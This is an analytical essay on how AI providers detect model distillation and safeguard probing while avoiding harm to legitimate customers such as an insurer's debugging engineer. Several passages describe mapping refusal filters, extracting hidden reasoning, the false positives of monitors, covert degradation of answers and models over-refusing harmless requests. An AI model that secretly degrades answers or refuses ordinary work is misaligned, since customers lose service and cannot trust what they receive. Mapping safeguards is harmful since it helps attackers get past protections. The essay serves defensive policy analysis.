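Some of these changes would affect an innocent customer more than others. The insurer's staff might not care about a different style, but a test suite that compares wording would start to fail. If the model reasoned less, it might miss a contradiction between two dates in a letter. A different but correct route to the answer wouldn't harm a summary, but it could mislead an engineer trying to find out how the model normally reaches that answer.

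The Next Web objects that providers would be degrading service for people they have proved nothing against, and that every false positive would be an ordinary customer "fed worse answers with no way to know". The agencies do want providers to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but the insurer's engineer is in neither group and would not be told.

SecureWorld points out that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether their own answers are being secretly altered too. Thezvi made the same complaint about Fable. The advisory makes this suspicion harder to dispel, because a provider that follows it can't honestly tell customers that it never secretly alters answers, and customers may doubt that assurance from a provider that doesn't follow it.

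### How an investigation can make a customer look worse

Hidden alteration could also create a loop. In the insurer's case, it would work like this:

1. The engineer's 300 variants set off a detector, and the provider secretly reduces the depth of reasoning on the insurer's account.
2. The summaries get worse, and the insurer's test suite begins to fail.
3. The engineer has changed nothing, so the engineer investigates. This means rerunning the suite, asking the model for its reasoning, and comparing its answers with those from a second account or a cloud service.
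4. The monitor records repeated prompts, requests for reasoning and a quality check across several routes. The agencies associate all of these with distillers.
5. The account's score rises, and the provider keeps the alteration in place or strengthens it.

The mistake lies in how the provider reads the fourth step. Suppose 4% of flagged accounts are adversarial, as in the earlier example, and distillers check the quality of their answers five times as often as customers do. A provider that sees one of these checks multiplies the odds by five, from 4:96 to 20:96, and raises its estimate from 4% to 17%. If it then sees a second sign of the same strength and treats it as independent of the first, the estimate rises to 51%.

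But the factor of five applies to customers whose answers are normal. When the provider alters a customer's answers, it gives that customer a reason to investigate. If these customers investigate as often as distillers do, the correct factor is one and the probability stays at 4%.

The published accounts of the advisory do not describe any customer caught in such a loop, so this remains a prediction. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence against it, because the customer would see only that the model had got worse.

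Open refusals can start a milder version of this cycle. The engineer responds by sending more variants, which also look suspicious, but can see when one gets through and will stop there. If answers are secretly altered, the engineer has no sign of what would end the cycle.

### What a missed attacker costs

A provider that avoids all these harms by ignoring its monitor will let attackers through, and some of them can do far more damage than a broken application. The Frontier Model Forum warns that malicious actors can copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. The provider has no control over the copy, so it cannot block dangerous requests as it can with its own model.

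The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reports that distilled models are already in use, or proposed for use, in surveillance and in military and cyber operations. Just Security argues for government action because of the risk that copied capabilities will reach China's military and intelligence services. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers make a lasting gain from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI begins to speed up its own development. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce, in its reply to the September advisory, called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

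The harm from failing to notice someone mapping a safeguard depends on what the safeguard protects. If the prober learns only which claim letters a model won't summarise, the harm is slight. A map of Fable's biology filter would be much more serious, because Anthropic judged that the same model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. The map does harm only if someone uses it, but by then the provider has lost its best chance to intervene.

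The threshold rule depends on how much harm results from missing one account, which also differs between the two kinds of attack. Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak. If they contributed equally, missing one let through about 0.03% of the campaign, unless that account would have led investigators to the rest. A prober can map a safeguard from a single account, so missing that account may allow all the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent.

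The rule requires estimates of harm that the published figures on either side don't provide. For false alarms, evaluators have counted refusals and compared scores, and Anthropic has measured the effect of loosening a filter. Those figures don't measure how long an application was down or how many researchers gave up on a project, but outsiders can check some of them by resending the same questions.

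For adversarial probing that goes undetected, the accusers mostly report how much was taken. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Anthropic's claims about distillation contain too few facts to be fully believable. Even if every count is right, 151 million exchanges don't show how much Alibaba's models improved. Khilar measured a gain, but only in small models learning school maths.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claimed that it matched Claude Fable 5. US agencies say Moonshot used data from Fable to train it. Measuring how much that data contributed is hard for a model as large as K3, because someone would have to train it again without the data.

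## Ways to decide with less guessing about intent

A provider that can't tell the engineer from the prober by their queries can still find out who is asking, limit what anyone can obtain, give customers an official way to debug, or respond in steps it can reverse. Providers already do some of each.

### Checking who is asking

Anthropic used data it had collected in the ordinary course of business to trace distillation campaigns to laboratories. A provider can also ask customers to prove who they are. Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that OpenAI was considering mandatory checks for organisations that wanted certain new models. The checks now affect debugging too. OpenAI warns developers that they may have to verify their organisation before getting summaries of its latest models' reasoning.

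OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two kinds of check. A business check can require the company's legal name, address, registration number and official documents. An identity check requires a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. That limit would hamper a large network, since 20,000 verified accounts would need the documents of 20,000 people, real or forged. It would be less of an obstacle to the prober, who needs only one account.

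Verification is also better at clearing customers than at exposing attackers. Suppose 4% of flagged accounts are adversarial, as in the earlier example, and 60% of the customers among them but only 6% of the attackers have passed a business check. The probability that an account is adversarial then falls to about 0.4% if it has passed the check, but rises only to about 9% if it hasn't. A missing check is weak evidence of an attack because many honest customers never complete one.

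Some customers can't complete ID verification. A freelance engineer with several clients can't verify each client's organisation with the same ID. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer wrote that a Taiwanese ID in Chinese had failed to match an account in English. The developer changed the account to match a passport, but the system didn't allow a second attempt. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user complained of being denied access without a reason after the ID had passed.

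These individual complaints show how little a rejected customer can do, but not how often the checks fail. In an older thread, *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, someone answering for OpenAI offered to forward suspected mistakes for manual review. OpenAI now says that nobody can manually override a result and that it can't give further details of a decision, though some customers may be able to retry or appeal. Rejected customers keep the access they already had.

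Another user in the older thread got an organisation verified by making their spouse an administrator. The check confirmed that someone at the organisation had an acceptable ID, but not who sends the queries.

The requirement can also affect customers who use OpenAI's models only through another product. Make, which sells software for automating office work, told customers to verify their OpenAI organisation or switch models if their AI agents used OpenAI's reasoning models.

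Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. These routes also serve students, independent researchers and new companies, who tend to have the least paperwork to show. Anthropic did not say how many genuine applicants the stricter checks turn away.

### Slowing accounts to see where the work goes

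Khilar proposes a test of whether accounts work together. The provider slows a flagged group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watches a second group. If the second group becomes busier whenever the first is slowed, the two probably share work.

Over 12 weeks, there are 4,094 possible schedules in which the provider slows the group at least once but not every week. The provider calculates how much busier the second group was in the slow weeks, then repeats the calculation as if it had followed each of the other schedules. If only 40 of the 4,094 give a difference at least as large as the real one, a difference that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Trends in ordinary traffic can't invalidate the test, because the provider chose the weeks at random. The provider needs at least seven weeks to get a probability below 1%, because six weeks allow only 62 schedules, so even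 the clearest result would have a probability of 1.6%.

Khilar simulated the test with traffic from WildChat and a campaign of 50 accounts. When the flagged group contained about half of the campaign's accounts and the remaining accounts took over their work, the test detected the campaign in every run. A campaign that didn't move its work escaped detection but lost 40% of its throughput. In 120 runs where no work moved, the test raised one false alarm at the 1% level.

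Khilar then simulated a benign team of 20 accounts that shared a queue of work, with half of the accounts flagged. When the provider slowed the flagged accounts, the others took over their work, which is how engineers often design such systems. The test gave a false positive in 82% to 98% of runs. Khilar also estimates that a provider would slow 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected.

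A related test had the same weakness. In a small simulation, the provider ended each answer with one of four equivalent suggestions for a next question, chosen at random. It then checked whether accounts followed suggestions that only other accounts had seen. When a campaign followed 10% of those suggestions, the test detected it within four weeks 62% of the time. The detection rate was the same for a benign team that shared answers. Both tests detect cooperation between accounts, which is useful if the account holders claim to be unconnected, but an insurer's engineers have good reason to cooperate.

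### Limiting what anyone can obtain

A provider can worry less about intent if its answers are less useful to attackers. Anthropic's preserved thinking rule, which took effect in August 2026, does this for hidden reasoning.

Software that holds a conversation with a model usually resends the whole conversation with every new message. This includes Claude's earlier reasoning, which Anthropic returns in encrypted blocks. According to Anthropic, distillers commonly edit earlier parts of a conversation to get Claude to reveal the reasoning. Its servers now check that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything differs, the request returns an error. Customers can instead have the servers drop the affected blocks, and Claude then answers without that reasoning.

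| Model | Accounts opened before 31 August 2026 | Accounts opened since |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Rule applies | Rule applies |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Rule doesn't apply | Rule applies |

The rule also covers customers who reach these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, comply automatically, but some customers have to change their software. Anthropic expects this will most often be software that shortens long conversations by summarising older turns. Software that inserts reminders into earlier messages or changes the available tools during a session may also need changes. Anthropic offers test versions of replacement features for shortening conversations and changing tools. Dropping the blocks is only a stopgap, because it can greatly increase how much text Claude writes, and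 therefore the bill.

Protecting claimants' privacy takes extra work. If the insurer deletes a claimant's name from a stored conversation, Anthropic tells it to also delete every block of reasoning after the name first appears.

The rule doesn't affect the 300 variants, since each is a new conversation with no earlier reasoning. It would matter if a long conversation between the insurer's staff and the assistant went wrong at the tenth turn, and the engineer wanted to replay that turn with one line removed from the system prompt and everything else unchanged. The edit makes the earlier reasoning unusable, so the replay would lack both the line and the reasoning. The engineer could make the comparison fair by also replaying the original conversation without its reasoning, but then neither replay would reproduce the conditions in which the fault occurred.

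On several of these models, reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or one linked to it. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to move transcripts to new accounts after a ban. A consultant who copies a client's failed conversation into an unlinked account will also lose the reasoning, with no error message. Accounts within the same parent organisation are linked automatically, so the insurer's own engineers should be able to share a transcript.

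OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2, but its servers remove the affected reasoning and let the request continue. The response can give the reason for the removal, such as an edited history or a different end user. An insurer that follows OpenAI's advice to send an identifier for each user may therefore lose the reasoning when one employee takes over a colleague's conversation. OpenAI's check is more lenient in one respect: a customer can delete a whole item from the history without triggering it, as long as the remaining items are unchanged.

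Neither company has said how much these rules reduce distillation. The rules protect hidden reasoning, but ordinary answers can still be collected. Diao and colleagues try to make those answers less useful for training. A model's software normally uses a fresh random number, called a seed, to vary its answers. Their method derives the seed from the subject of a question and the number of times that account has asked about it. Two accounts that each ask about the same subject for the third time get the same seed, so their answers tend to be similar. Someone with one account notices nothing, because the seed changes every time.

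In the simplest version of the method, which leaves out the questions, the error from learning on a limited sample normally shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(K·T)

where K is the number of accounts and T the number of answers each one collects. With shared seeds, it shrinks only in proportion to

1 / √T

With 100 accounts and 900 answers each, the first expression is 1/300 and the second is 1/30, so the distiller gets no benefit from the other 99 accounts. In experiments with images, mathematics and code, models trained on answers collected this way performed worse.

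The method assumes that an honest user typically has one account. Suppose the engineer ran the same letter once from each of five accounts to see how often the model refused it. Because the accounts shared a seed, all five runs could end in refusal, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the model always refuses the letter. Running it five times from one account would avoid this mistake. The prober also has one account, and so would get the same varied answers as any customer.

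### Judging the answer, or everyone who might ask

OpenAI's safe completions apply the same idea to the content of an answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes training that penalises unsafe answers in proportion to how harmful they are. It rewards the model for completing the request, or for helping indirectly if full help would be unsafe. The model can therefore give part of an answer or suggest a safer alternative where it might once have refused.

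OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than the older o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and considerably more helpful. Its remaining mistakes were less severe. Other differences between the two models could explain these results, but OpenAI says controlled experiments showed the same improvements.

If the model refuses fewer harmless letters, the engineer has less to debug and the prober has fewer refusals to map. The method is weaker against harm that builds up over many answers. Each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February could have been safe by itself and still useful for training a competitor's model.

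Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, suggests imagining 1,000 users who all send the same message. Claude can't check what any of them intends, so its decision is more like a policy for the whole group. In one example, the users ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should tell them what not to mix. It should be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions for making the gas.

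Anthropic gives no formula, but a simple version of the test is possible. Let q be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, B the benefit to each honest sender, and H the harm from each misuse. Answering does more good than harm when

(1 − q)·B > q·H

If one sender in 1,000 would misuse the answer, Claude should decline when the harm from that one misuse is more than 999 times the benefit to an honest sender. Anthropic says some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one user in a million could cause harm with them. Other tasks are acceptable even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small.

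The same question about why Claude refused can therefore deserve different answers. Claude can tell 1,000 people which sentence made it refuse to help with a claim letter, even if 900 of them are probing it, but it should be much warier of telling them which phrase made it refuse a request about culturing a pathogen.

Imagining the people who might send a request can be misleading when one person sends most of the messages. Suppose that 999 customers each ask once for Claude's full reasoning, and one distiller asks 9,001 times. The distiller is 0.1% of the people but sends 90% of the messages. The test also depends on the model's judgement, and a separate safety classifier can still block a request the model would have answered.

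### An official way to debug

Customers who can get an explanation through an official channel have less need for methods that look suspicious. The main substitute for seeing a model's hidden reasoning is a summary of it, which both Anthropic and OpenAI offer.

Reasoning summaries are an unreliable debugging tool. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a reply acknowledged that GPT-5.2 still sometimes returned an empty summary. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, warns that the summarizing model's instructions may change, so an engineer who sees a different summary in March than in February can't assume that the reasoning changed.

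A summary can also omit important parts of the reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, the reasoning acknowledged an influential hint in 69.7% of cases. If summaries preserved a hypothetical 90% of those acknowledgements, the engineer would see the hint acknowledged in only about 63% of cases.

AWS tells customers who want the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact their account team. This arrangement lets staff consider who the customer is, but it favours companies large enough to have an account team.

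Refusal labels are more useful for deciding which part of the system to investigate. Anthropic labels only the refusals that come from a classifier. If the model itself declines in an ordinary answer, the response has no label, and the engineer should look at the system prompt or the letter. If refusals in the "reasoning extraction" category persist after rewording, the engineer can send support the request ID, which identifies the exact request. If the provider keeps no text, though, support may not be able to use the ID to find the letter.

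Official channels can also make a monitor more accurate. In an earlier invented example, demands for the word-for-word hidden reasoning were 20 times as common among probers as among customers. If half of the customers who made that demand used summaries instead, the ratio would rise to 40. But customers who fail verification may have no access to summaries, so they would still have to ask in their prompts and would stand out more than before.

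The system prompt is easier to handle, because a developer, unlike an outside user, can change it. Anthropic wants Claude to keep a confidential system prompt private but admit that it exists. Without an instruction about confidentiality, Claude may reveal the prompt if that seems appropriate. The insurer's engineer can therefore allow disclosure in a test copy of the assistant while keeping the prompt confidential in the version that staff use.

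Anthropic also wants Claude to say when it isn't fully helping, even if it doesn't say why. That would keep the engineer from searching for a bug that doesn't exist. But none of these channels reliably shows which sentence caused a refusal, so the engineer may still need to send the variants.

### Warnings, reviews and appeals

A provider can also start with a measure that does little harm if the provider is wrong about the customer. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a chance for the customer to change their behaviour before a suspension. Possible reasons for a warning include attempts to get around safety filters and "excessive or abnormal usage patterns", and the engineer's activity that afternoon could match either.

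OpenAI advises avoiding prompts that may lead to prohibited content. This doesn't help an engineer trying to find out why a harmless letter gets refused. But the engineer can appeal through a link in the warning email.

Khilar recommends human review before any enforcement and estimates that one of the monitors in that study would flag about 160 benign accounts a week in a population of 100,000. Two full-time reviewers could handle these if each review took half an hour. But the monitors worked badly when attackers were rare, so the reviewers might spend all their time on innocent customers.

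Human reviewers are most useful when they can consider evidence outside the queries. The engineer could show them the original claim, the software that failed and a colleague's report of the problem. The prober would have to forge all of this, and a reviewer could call the insurer to check. But the claim contains personal information, so the insurer may not be free to send it. If the insurer keeps its own logs and receives the flags, its staff can review the case without sending the claim anywhere.

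Safety researchers need a different kind of protection, because they may deliberately test safeguards even though the provider's terms forbid it. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. It suggested that independent institutions could help decide who qualifies, so that companies wouldn't choose their own critics. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to share reports among affected companies.

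Disclosure rules reduce the need to guess intent, because a provider can see whether a researcher reported a flaw promptly and kept it private until there was a fix. But the provider learns this only after the testing, and an attacker who joins the programme could report some flaws and withhold others. Admitting only researchers from well-known institutions in response would exclude independent ones. Anthropic's stricter checks on security research programmes involve the same trade-off.

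### The engineer and the prober under each approach

The table assumes that the prober has one account, is willing to lie and wants only to map which claim letters the model refuses.

| Measure | The engineer | The prober | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Passes if the insurer's documents are in order | Can pass with a genuine ID, or keep using unverified access | Only if the prober won't give a name |
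| Throttling test | Works more slowly for weeks, and may set off the alarm if the insurer's accounts share work | Works more slowly but sets off no alarm | No, and it could point to the insurer |
| Preserved thinking | Can still send the variants, but may have trouble replaying long conversations | Can still send the variants | No |
| Safe completions | Is more likely to get the summary at once | Finds fewer refusals to map | No, but the difference matters less |
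| Summaries and refusal labels | May need fewer experiments | Learns which policy area caused a block | No |
| Warning and human review | Can explain and provide evidence from the insurer | Has to invent a company and a claim | Often, if the reviewer checks the evidence |

Preserved thinking would matter more if the prober wanted Claude's hidden reasoning, and the throttling test would matter more if the prober ran a network of accounts. Neither measure works well against an attacker who only needs to know whether a letter gets through.

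If the provider named the sentence that caused the refusal, the engineer would not need to run most of the experiments. The same information would help the prober, but that matters little for claim letters, so the provider could explain those refusals precisely to everyone. For a biology filter, it could give precise explanations only to verified customers whose work requires them, and have a person review unusual requests.

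Even then, an employee of a real insurer could pass every check, debug a real fault and sell the results. The provider would have no reason to suspect the employee, but if the results later turned up in an attack, the provider would know which company to contact.
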